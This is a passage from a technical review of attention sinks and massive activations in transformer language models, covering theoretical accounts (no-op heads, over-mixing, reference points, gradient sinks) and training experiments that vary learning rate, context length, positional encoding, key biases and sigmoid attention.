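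$$\beta_{22}=\prod_{d=1}^{D}A^{(d)}_{22},$$

where $D$ is the number of layers. If no layer has a sink, each factor is at least $\epsilon$, so $\beta_{22}\ge\epsilon^D$, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. But $\epsilon^D$ shrinks rapidly. For $\epsilon=0.1$ it is 0.0001 with four layers and $10^{-32}$ with 32. In a model as deep as Llama 2 7B, the guarantee would apply only at errors far below what computer arithmetic can normally resolve.

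The proof also guarantees only one sink somewhere in the network, while surveys find far more. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads exceed the usual threshold. Not every head had a sink in the small models that Ran-Milo trained. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head put almost no attention on BOS, although others had strong sinks. These models had residual connections, which the proof does not cover, so sinks can form in this task under more realistic conditions.

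Without softmax, the same task needs no sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides the result by the number of non-BOS tokens so far. Ran-Milo gives an explicit solution in which a score is 1 if the attending token is the trigger and the other token is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. The trigger then gives each of the $j-1$ relevant tokens a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which yields the exact average. All other tokens give zero attention to everything, including BOS, so the error is zero. The division is necessary because ReLU scores alone could produce a sum but not an average.

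The impossibility proof relies on two properties of softmax. The weights add up to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never raises the weight of any other token. Miller's formula lacks the first property, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This is good evidence that normalization causes the sinks in this task. Training experiments are needed to determine whether replacing softmax also removes sinks from full language models.

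### From the trigger task to language models

The theorem proves that sinks are necessary for this task under softmax, but not that a language model needs them, since nobody has shown that predicting text requires heads of this kind. The main evidence that real heads work similarly comes from individual cases. Besides the apostrophe head, Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in code but is dormant on Wikipedia text.

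Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. For example, the default output can be any constant vector, not just zero. Attention weights sum to one, so adding a constant vector to every value adds the same vector to every output, and much the same proof works. This matters because sinks in Llama 2 7B contribute a nearly constant nonzero vector.

Other assumptions matter more. The task supplies a BOS token without content, whereas many models also form sinks at an ordinary first word. The earlier weight analysis showed that early layers can turn such a word's vector into a nearly constant one, so later heads may still have a BOS-like token available. More importantly, a full transformer can produce no net change without a sink, because a later block could subtract what a head has written or several heads could cancel one another's outputs. The theorem does not explain why training would favor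 a sink over these alternatives, although a sink is probably the simplest.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues start from the network as a whole. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's information with an average over other tokens. If this happens too often, the tokens become hard to tell apart. In its strongest form, called rank collapse, the vectors of all $n$ tokens are close to their common average:

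$$\left\lVert H-\tfrac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top H\right\rVert_F<\Delta .$$

Here each row of $H$ is one token's vector, and multiplying $H$ by $\tfrac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ replaces each row with the average of all rows. Representational collapse requires only that the last two tokens have nearly the same vector, $\lVert h_n-h_{n-1}\rVert<\Delta$, so the model has to make nearly the same prediction from both. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, up to a constant factor in $\Delta$, but the converse is false. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that in networks made only of attention layers, token vectors approach rank collapse extremely fast as depth increases. Residual connections and feed-forward blocks slow this down.

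To see what sinks contribute, Barbero and colleagues bound how strongly the final vector of token $j$ can react to a change in the starting vector of token $i$:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar A^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}$$

Each term in the sum is one path by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$, moving to a later token or staying in place at each layer. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. A step from token $b$ to token $a$ has weight $\bar A_{ab}$, which is $a$'s attention to $b$ over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection if $a=b$. The constant $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change.

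The first token attends only to itself, so no path from a later word passes through it. Any attention that goes to the first token therefore comes off the weights of the other paths. For example, take one head per layer, set $C$ and the residual term to 1, and let every token give the first token a share $s$ of its attention. A token's remaining weights add up to $1-s$. Its total sensitivity to all tokens except the first, itself included, is then at most

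$$(1+1-s)^L=(2-s)^L .$$

With 32 layers, this is about 4.3 billion for $s=0$ and 21 for $s=0.9$.

The example also shows why deeper models should have stronger sinks. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so the sink's share would have to rise from 90% to about 98% to keep the limit at 21. The higher sink rates in larger Llama 3.1 models fit this prediction, although these models also differ in ways other than depth.

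Barbero and colleagues also predict stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, but this doesn't follow as directly from the bound. In the example, $(2-s)^L$ doesn't depend on text length, because a longer text divides the same attention among more tokens. Representational collapse is a better reason to expect stronger sinks. If a head attends evenly to all tokens, its output at position $n+1$ differs from its output at position $n$ by at most $2V_{\max}/(n+1)$. Neighboring outputs therefore become more alike as the text gets longer, so a sink that prevents even averaging becomes more useful. Training experiments have tested this prediction.

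This is only an upper bound, so a high value doesn't mean that a model is sensitive. The bound can also be extremely loose because of the factor $C^L$, which is more than 400,000 for a 32-layer model with $C=1.5$.

The second, more serious limitation is that the bound treats attention weights as fixed and doesn't differentiate through the softmax. Changing a word also changes queries and keys, which can turn a dormant head into an active one. The bound therefore leaves out the switching that defines heads like the apostrophe head. The one-word test in Gemma 7B did include such effects, but the missing BOS token may have damaged the model in other ways.

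The bound also does not explain why heads attend to the first token, since a token that attended only to itself would take in nothing from other tokens either. The no-op argument does explain this, because a token's own value vector is rarely close to zero, while the sink's usually is.

### Separate roles for sinks and massive activations

Barbero and colleagues proposed that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) extends this over-mixing argument to massive activations, proposing that they limit mixing between the sink token and all the others.

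The second kind of mixing is a risk when the sink is an ordinary word. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first word, it could copy that word's content to every position. In the earlier example from Llama 2 7B, massive activations reduced the rest of the sink token's vector to about 1/240 of its usual size after normalization. With 90% of the attention on the sink, the other tokens would then receive about 0.4% of the content that full attention to the same word would normally pass on. Massive activations also limit how much other tokens change the sink. When the sink is a full stop in the middle of a text, it takes in values from earlier words, but these hardly change a vector whose norm is in the thousands.

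If this account is right, a sink shouldn't need a massive activation once something else keeps its content from spreading. The paper reports that when massive activations were entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector was indeed enough to bring the sinks back. Its theory also explains why gating, key biases and changes to normalization can eliminate massive activations while mostly preserving sinks, which agrees with results from the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained with a different normalization. They distinguish the two phenomena somewhat differently, describing massive activations as a constant that serves the whole network and sinks as a tool of individual heads.

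Massive activations also compress the representations in a layer, meaning that a few directions account for most of the size of the matrix $H$. This effect is easy to confuse with over-mixing. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that massive activations necessarily cause it. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the compression appeared in the middle layers together with attention sinks, at the point where the BOS token's vector became extremely long.

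A rough calculation for Llama 2 7B shows why. The first token's vector has a length of about 3,044, and an ordinary token's vector about 12.8. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token alone accounts for

$$\frac{3044^2}{3044^2+999\times12.8^2}\approx 98\%$$

of the sum of all squared values. The matrix is therefore close to rank one, however different the other 999 tokens are from one another. Low rank in the middle layers is not evidence of over-mixing unless the measurement leaves out the sink token.

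### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that tokens need a shared point of reference to represent how they relate to one another, much as positions on a map need an origin. They distinguish three arrangements. Llama, Mistral and Gemma have a single reference point at the BOS token, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, and BERT-type models have one at each end of the text.

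They attribute the single reference point to rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method by which most current models encode position. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first token has position 0, so its key isn't rotated, and Ruscio and colleagues think this gives it a computational advantage. But the score of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

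$$(R_iq)^\top(R_jk)=q^\top R_{j-i}\,k ,$$

which depends only on the distance between them. Numbering the tokens from 500 instead of 0 would rotate the first token's key and leave every score unchanged. The lack of rotation therefore can't be an advantage in itself.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In a separate experiment, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token always does. The table shows the resulting sink rates, in percent, for 64-token texts without a BOS token.

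| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, other rotation | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

The rotation hardly matters, but isolation creates a strong sink, along with large activations, in four of the five models. Mistral 7B has few sinks at an ordinary first word to begin with. Kiya and colleagues changed only the key's rotation, so RoPE could still have some influence through the queries.

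They propose that the decisive factor is an attention output that contains only one token's value. Repeating a single token produces such an output without any change to the model, because all the values are then the same. In three of the models, repeated tokens at the start of a text reliably had massive activations until a different token appeared, and later tokens did not. In Mistral and Pythia, the result depended on which token was repeated. These experiments explain a sink's location better than the reference-point account does, but not its purpose.

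The other evidence from Ruscio and colleagues is mostly descriptive. They turned attention weights into graphs and found that Llama's graphs are star-shaped, with one token in the center. Any model in which most tokens attend to the first one would produce such a graph, whatever the reason. Some of the differences between model families are also small. Llama 3.2 3B averages 1.00 reference tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B averages 1.23. Ruscio and colleagues also suggest that the sink's short key keeps it from dominating a head's output, but keys only affect the attention scores. The length of the sink's value vector determines how much it adds to the output.

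In the geometric account, a token orients itself by adding the reference token's value to its own vector, so if that value is close to zero, the token has little to orient by. The geometric view can still be useful in practice. Su and colleagues describe methods that use a token's angle to the sink to decide which parts of the cache to keep, because tokens nearly perpendicular to the sink tend to be more informative. But the usefulness of these methods doesn't show that the model itself uses the sink as a reference point.

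### One function or several

The no-op and over-mixing arguments often describe the same behavior. When a head gives nearly all of its attention to a token with a tiny value vector, it outputs almost nothing and so mixes almost no information between tokens. For a dormant head in a deep model, it therefore makes little sense to ask whether its real function is to do nothing or to prevent over-mixing.

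Over-mixing builds up through repeated averaging over many layers, but a one-layer model with a single attention head develops a sink when trained on Ran-Milo's task. Over-mixing is therefore not necessary for a sink to form, though it could still make sinks stronger or more common in deep networks.

There is also evidence that sinks don't all do the same thing. Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks in the largest version of the vision transformer DINOv2. In early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, as the no-op argument predicts. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every image patch, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

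They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final vectors. Setting the values to zero changed these vectors little in the first group but a lot in the second. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value, so most of what these sinks broadcast is constant across images. Of all the sinks discussed here, they come closest to a reference point. Still, adding the same vector to every patch leaves the differences between patches unchanged, so broadcasting a constant doesn't amount to over-mixing either.

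Nobody has yet sorted the sinks of large language models in this way. The constant contribution of sinks in Llama 2 7B suggests that some of them may also broadcast. The two main arguments also lead to different predictions about training. If over-mixing drives sinks, deeper models should have stronger sinks even when each head's function applies equally often. If sinks mainly give heads a no-op, their strength should depend on how often each head's function applies, and depth should matter only if deeper models have more specialized heads.

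## Training experiments on when sinks form

If sinks let attention heads act as no-ops, a head should learn a sink whenever its function applies at some tokens but not others. Guo and colleagues tested this on a task simple enough to follow throughout training.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

In the Bigram-Backcopy task, each text is a BOS token followed by a string of characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character. Guo and colleagues took these probabilities from Shakespeare's text. The three most frequent characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. The character after a trigger is always a copy of the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by another "a".

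A model needs attention only at triggers, because elsewhere the current character is enough to make the best possible prediction. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head. At triggers, the head attended to the previous character. At all other characters, it attended mostly to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector. Zeroing the head's output destroyed the model's ability to copy but left its other predictions intact. Zeroing the feed-forward block instead reduced those other predictions to near chance, while copying remained much better than chance.

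Guo and colleagues call this the active-dormant mechanism. Their example from a real model is the Llama 2 7B head mentioned earlier (head 25 in layer 16, counting from zero), which is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia text. This contrast is between kinds of text rather than single tokens, so the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is a closer match to the toy task. Barbero and colleagues describe that head as a real-world example of the task.

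### Why the sink keeps growing after the task is learned

The one-layer model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but the sink kept growing. The BOS token's score rose until about step 100,000, while its value vector kept shrinking.

To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which training changes only the BOS token's score $\alpha$ at non-trigger characters and its value vector $\beta$. All other tokens have a score of 0. At a non-trigger character, the model's output is

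$$\log p + \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + u}{e^{\alpha}+M},$$

where $\log p$ is the correct prediction from the feed-forward block, $M$ is the number of tokens other than BOS, and $u$ is the sum of their values. The attention term can only make this prediction worse, unless it adds the same number to every character's score, which the final softmax ignores.

The two variables reinforce each other. If $\beta$ is harmless, a higher $\alpha$ reduces the influence of $u$ without worsening the prediction, so $\alpha$ rises. A high $\alpha$ in turn means that $\beta$ makes up nearly all of the head's output, so training removes whatever part of $\beta$ disturbs the prediction. With random starting values and 64 characters, this leaves $\beta$ at about an eighth of its original length.

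The score grows slowly. Near the optimum, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the disturbance, which is itself proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. Gradient descent therefore raises $\alpha$ at a rate proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, which gives

$$\alpha(t) \approx \tfrac12 \log t .$$

Training ten times as long adds only about 1.15 to the score. That is half the earlier estimate, which was based on a loss proportional to the disturbance itself.

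The theorem does not prove that a sink must form, because for any $\alpha$, even a small one, there is a $\beta$ that cancels $u$ exactly and minimizes the loss. But this solution depends on the simplification that $u$ is the same at every position. In actual sequences $u$ varies, so a fixed $\beta$ can't cancel it everywhere, which may be why the trained models end up with a large $\alpha$.

Guo and colleagues then checked the predictions against saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B. As in the toy task, the sink's value vectors shrank throughout training, and its scores became nearly the same for all attending tokens. It was unclear whether the scores grew logarithmically.

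On the toy task, the BOS token's residual stream became unusually large only in models with at least three layers. It grew roughly linearly during training, but stayed at a normal size when Guo and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a parameter can keep changing at nearly the same rate after its gradient has become tiny. This could help explain why massive activations grow far beyond the size at which further growth affects attention, which the no-op argument does not explain.

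### Gradient sinks

Chen, Lin and Yao, in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose a different reason for the size of massive activations. Training works backwards from the loss to find out how each internal vector should change. The gradients pass through an attention head with the same weights as the values, but in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t\ge s} A_{ts}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_t}.$$

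A token that receives attention from all later tokens also receives gradients from them. Suppose every later token in a 2,048-token text gives the first token 90% of its attention, and the gradient of each token's output has length 1. The gradient of the first token's value then has length about 1,840 if all these gradients point the same way, and about 41 if their directions are unrelated.

Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradients at the input to the attention blocks in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens, and they call such a token a gradient sink.

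RMSNorm weakens this gradient on its way back into the residual stream. Its effect on a gradient is at most

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d},$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned scales and $h$ is the token's vector before normalization. In the earlier Llama 2 7B example, the first token's vector is about 240 times as long as an ordinary one, so this limit is 240 times lower. On this account, massive activations relieve the gradient pressure that sinks create.

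If so, another way of relieving the pressure should keep massive activations small without removing the sinks. To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v .$$

The constant $C$ is learned separately for each head. Long value vectors and their gradients pass through V-scale almost unchanged, but short vectors and their gradients shrink. If the squared length of a sink's value is $C/100$, only 1–3% of its gradient gets through. Because V-scale shortens the values as well as their gradients, the team trained a control that changed only the gradients.

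In 0.3-billion-parameter models, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained strong, while the first token's residual stream became much smaller. The gradient-only control had a similar effect. In a 1-billion-parameter model, V-scale also preserved sinks and reduced large activations, and perplexity on WikiText was practically the same as the baseline's (22.83 against 22.84).

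The control is good evidence that gradients through the sink's value help produce massive activations, but weaker evidence that massive activations grow because they reduce those gradients. Gradient descent lowers the loss and does not directly reward small gradients. Early layers also learn what to write at the first token partly from the gradient that V-scale weakens, so the intervention may simply remove the signal that builds massive activations.

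### When sinks appear

Gu and colleagues ran the broadest set of training experiments on ordinary text. Their standard model has 60 million parameters and 10 layers, each with 8 attention heads. They trained it for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Each step used about 1 million tokens, so training made about four passes through the data.

Sinks first appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common from then on. The final sink rate was 18.2%, compared with 99% for Llama 3 8B. A model with 1 billion parameters reached 45.1%.

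Larger models also form sinks early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found the first sinks in Pythia 1B by step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, in several middle and late layers at once. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral, had its first sinks by step 5,000, or 0.4% of training, also in the middle layers. One of its early layers had none until about halfway through training. The study used only ten checkpoints per model, so sinks may have formed somewhat earlier.

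### Learning rate, weight decay and data

With 20,000 training steps, Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 2.9% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 32.2% at 0.0008. A low learning rate also slows learning in general, so they also ran the lower rates for more steps, keeping the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps constant.

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
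| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

The model with the fewest sinks predicts text best, so a low loss does not require a high sink rate.

Other researchers view sinks more favorably. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compared training runs at three learning rates and found that those with higher sink rates did better on later tests. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, call the sink rate a robust proxy for healthy optimization. This is plausible within a fixed training budget, because a badly chosen learning rate can both lower the sink rate and hurt performance. But one of their own runs, which kept the learning rate constant instead of letting it decay, had a higher sink rate (56.8% versus 46.0%) and worse perplexity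 (10.7 versus 10.1).

Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each training step, makes sinks more common up to a point. In the 60-million-parameter models, the sink rate was 15.2% without weight decay, 18.2% at the standard setting of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. At 5.0, the model hardly learned anything and had almost no sinks. Batch size had little effect on the sink rate.

Massive activations and the sink rate can change in opposite directions. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched off weight decay, the sink rate fell from 46.0% to 33.8%, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275. When they doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, the sink rate rose to 63.3% and the largest activation fell to 1,848. These results seem to conflict with the gradient-sink account, which suggests that more sinks should require larger activations, but they don't refute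 it, because the sink rate does not measure gradients.

Gu and colleagues also trained models on less data for the same number of steps. With 50 or 100 million tokens instead of 5 billion, the sink rate stayed below 1%. They attribute this to the amount of data, not to overfitting. However, these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks normally appear, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of less data from that of overfitting.

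### Moving the sink to another token

A sink can form at positions other than the first. Gu and colleagues trained models in which one position of every training text held the same fixed token. The sink rate was 74.1%, about four times the standard rate, when the fixed token was in first position. When it was in second or third position, about 69% of heads had their sink at that token and none had it at the first token.

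The second and third tokens can become sinks even though they can attend to earlier tokens, so a sink doesn't need to be isolated. A token that is the same in every text apparently makes an even better sink than an ordinary word in first position. This fits the idea that attention heads need a predictable key.

The sink token's content matters little. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of each training text with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.0%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second token, where the rate was 14.1%, compared with 2.0% at the first.

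In normal training, the first token is also often an arbitrary word, because developers usually join all documents into one long text and cut it into pieces of equal length, which can begin mid-sentence. Barbero and colleagues varied this packing in models with 120 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. In some runs, they also let tokens attend only within their own document.

| Training | Test text | Sink rate | Loss |
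|---|---|---|---|
| Documents joined, no fixed BOS | with BOS | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Documents joined, no fixed BOS | without BOS | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Documents joined, BOS always first | with BOS | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Documents joined, BOS always first | without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Documents separated, no BOS | without BOS | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Documents separated, BOS before each | with BOS | 83.3% | 2.67 |
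| Documents separated, BOS before each | without BOS | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Documents separated, BOS always first | with BOS | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Documents separated, BOS always first | without BOS | 0.00% | 7.78 |

The model described earlier that breaks down without its BOS token never had to turn an ordinary word into a sink during training. The models whose training sequences sometimes started with other tokens don't break down when BOS is missing.

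When each model gets the kind of input it was trained on, the loss stays between 2.67 and 2.70, although the sink rate ranges from 28% to 91%. Like the learning-rate runs, this suggests that a model can predict about as well with few sinks as with many.

Without BOS tokens, separating the documents cuts the sink rate from 65% to 28%, possibly because heads no longer have unrelated documents to ignore. But separation also shortens the text each token can attend to, so the result would fit equally well with the over-mixing account, which predicts more sinks in longer contexts.

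### Conflicting results on context length

Barbero and colleagues tested that prediction by training models with about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths, each on 5 billion tokens in total. Models trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with context length and then leveled off. The final losses were similar across the models.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with their 7-billion-parameter models. They varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss.

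| Positions with loss | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum training length hardly affects the sink rate, which is already 42% at 256 tokens. Leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the loss reduces the sink rate from 46% to 13% with no change in perplexity. A run with loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 has even fewer sinks, although it has about as many positions with loss as the standard run, so the drop can't be due to having fewer such positions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts, where they help heads concentrate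 on nearby tokens.

The disagreement about short contexts may come from differences in scale. The 7-billion-parameter models are almost 60 times as large as those of Barbero and colleagues and were trained on 20 times as many tokens. Sinks build up during training, and in the smaller models they built up more slowly when contexts were short. Training of the 128-token model may have stopped too early for sinks to form. Training it for longer would show whether short contexts prevent sinks or only delay them. Gu and colleagues also found no sinks in small models whose tokens could attend only to a short window of recent tokens, but in those models most tokens could not attend to the first one.

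The drop from 46% to 13% may have more to do with the metric, because the sink rate counts only attention to the first token. If the first 1,024 positions carry no loss, the model doesn't have to predict anything there, and any of these tokens could become a sink. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues trained models with a five-token prefix that carried no loss, sinks appeared among the prefix tokens, not only at the first. An activation of 38,470 also suggests that some token still has a very unusual role. Measuring attention to all 1,024 positions would show whether the sinks disappeared or moved. Text length also matters because the 64-token texts often used to measure sink rates would lie entirely within the positions without loss.

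If the sinks did disappear, this would be a serious problem for the over-mixing account. The models are as deep as the standard one and have contexts at least as long, so they should need sinks just as much.

The no-op account could explain the drop more easily. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ value vectors of length 1 with unrelated directions has an output of length $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.25 at the 16th token but only 0.03 at the 1,024th. A head that matters only at late positions can therefore keep its output close to zero without a sink. A long text is also more likely to contain something useful to the head, so the head needs a no-op less often. Nobody has tested this explanation.

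### Causal masking and positional encoding

The first token differs from the others in two ways that could make it a sink. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, and the positional encoding marks its position. To test whether the encoding matters, Gu and colleagues trained models that differed only in their positional encoding.

| Positional encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
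| None | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Absolute, fixed | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Absolute, learned | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Relative | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi (penalty for distance) | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |

The model without positional encoding has slightly more sinks than the one with RoPE, so sinks at the first token don't require positional encoding. Such a model can still use word order. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes this ability to the asymmetry of the causal mask.

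Kiya and colleagues reached the same conclusion in September 2026 by intervening on trained models. Changing the rotation of the first token's key had little effect, while forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself usually created a new sink there. Applying this restriction in only the first three layers produced 90–93% of the full effect in all five models, while applying it in middle or late layers did almost nothing. This agrees with the weight analyses, in which early layers turn the first token's vector in the direction that triggers massive activations.

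Each study supplies evidence the other lacks. Every model in Gu and colleagues' comparison has a causal mask, so the comparison can't show that the mask causes sinks. Kiya and colleagues imitated the mask's effect on a later token and got a sink, but their models had all trained with RoPE, which might have mattered during training. Gu and colleagues' model without positional encoding shows that RoPE isn't necessary.

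Positional encoding can still influence where a sink forms. Gu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL, using texts that repeat a single token. When they replaced the learned positional vector at the first position with the one from the fifth, the sink rate at the first token fell from 62.3% to 0.2%. When they swapped the two vectors, the sink moved to the fifth token, with a rate of 57.6%. The causal mask did not change, so in this model the sink follows the positional vector.

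Special tokens can also become sinks outside the first position. Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the 16th token in three models. At its new position, BOS had a sink rate of 76% in Llama 2 7B, 43% in Llama 3.2 3B and 64% in Mistral 7B. The ordinary token now in first position had a sink rate of about 90% in the two Llama models but only 17% in Mistral.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar result for the end-of-document token. In models with standard attention, this token became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests, depending on where it was inserted. The first token was then no longer the main sink, but the gradient of its value was still amplified 24- to 29-fold. A token can therefore remain a gradient sink after most of the attention has moved elsewhere.

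## Training experiments that change the architecture

If attention heads turn the first token into a sink because they need somewhere to put spare attention, a model that has such a place from the start should leave the first token alone. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by giving each head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$. Both are learned parameters and belong to no token in the text. If $d_h$ is the head's dimension and $b_i = q_i^\top k'/\sqrt{d_h}$ is the extra key's score, the head's output becomes

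$$o_i = \frac{e^{b_i}\,v' + \sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{b_i}+\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The model with an extra key in each attention head performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Another version, which started every text with a learned sink token, performed equally well but still had them. This is probably because a sink token passes through every layer like any other token, so the model still needs massive activations to keep its vector constant, whereas an extra key is directly available in each head.

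### Key biases

Gu and colleagues tested the key and the value separately in their 60-million-parameter models.

| Addition | Sink rate at the addition | Sink rate at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.1% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Key and value in each head | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key in each head, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
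| Value in each head, no key | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

A key bias paired with a zero value absorbs spare attention as well as one paired with a learned value, while a learned value alone has almost no effect. Models with a key bias also had no massive activations, whereas those with only a learned value or a sink token did. This supports the interpretation, drawn from the weight analyses, that massive activations help a model produce a constant key.

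Gu and colleagues then fixed the extra value at a nonzero vector and increased its length. At length 1, 70% of heads still had their sink at the extra key. That share fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, while the sink rate at the first token rose from almost zero to 26% and massive activations returned. The loss hardly changed, so the models apparently formed their own sink once the supplied one added too much to the residual stream. A useful sink therefore needs a value close to zero as well as a key that attracts attention.

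The key bias is a sink for about four times as many heads as the first token is in the standard model. One explanation is that many heads would benefit from a no-op, but such a small model hasn't learned to build one for all of them. If so, the extra no-ops help little, because the loss improves by only 0.01.

### Attention weights that need not add up to one

Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight that doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores:

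$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}.$$

Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, without normalization, lets a head give every token a weight near zero. This change cut the sink rate from 18.2% to 0.4% and slightly improved the loss, from 3.73 to 3.70. When the sigmoid weights were divided by their sum, the sink rate rose to 30.2%. The two sigmoid models differ only in this division, so this is strong evidence that forcing the weights to add up to one causes sinks.

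The result also holds in a model with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 2.5% with unnormalized sigmoid attention and 45.1% with softmax. Neither the small nor the large sigmoid model had massive activations. At this size, however, the sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07), which means about 3% higher perplexity.

Despite their low sink rates, sigmoid heads may be dormant just as often as softmax heads, without needing a sink. To make the rates comparable, Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum when measuring them. A head that gives each of 64 tokens a weight of 0.001 then counts as spreading its attention evenly, although it is practically switched off.

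Sigmoid attention can produce large outputs at the start of training, because when all scores are near 0, every weight is about 0.5. With 1,000 value vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the head's output has a length of about 16, compared with 0.03 under softmax. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the training instability that others have observed with sigmoid attention to these large initial outputs. Gu and colleagues had no stability problems when they fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model.

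### Removing massive activations but keeping sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared many designs in their 7-billion-parameter models, changing one part at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (head dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
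| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Head dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
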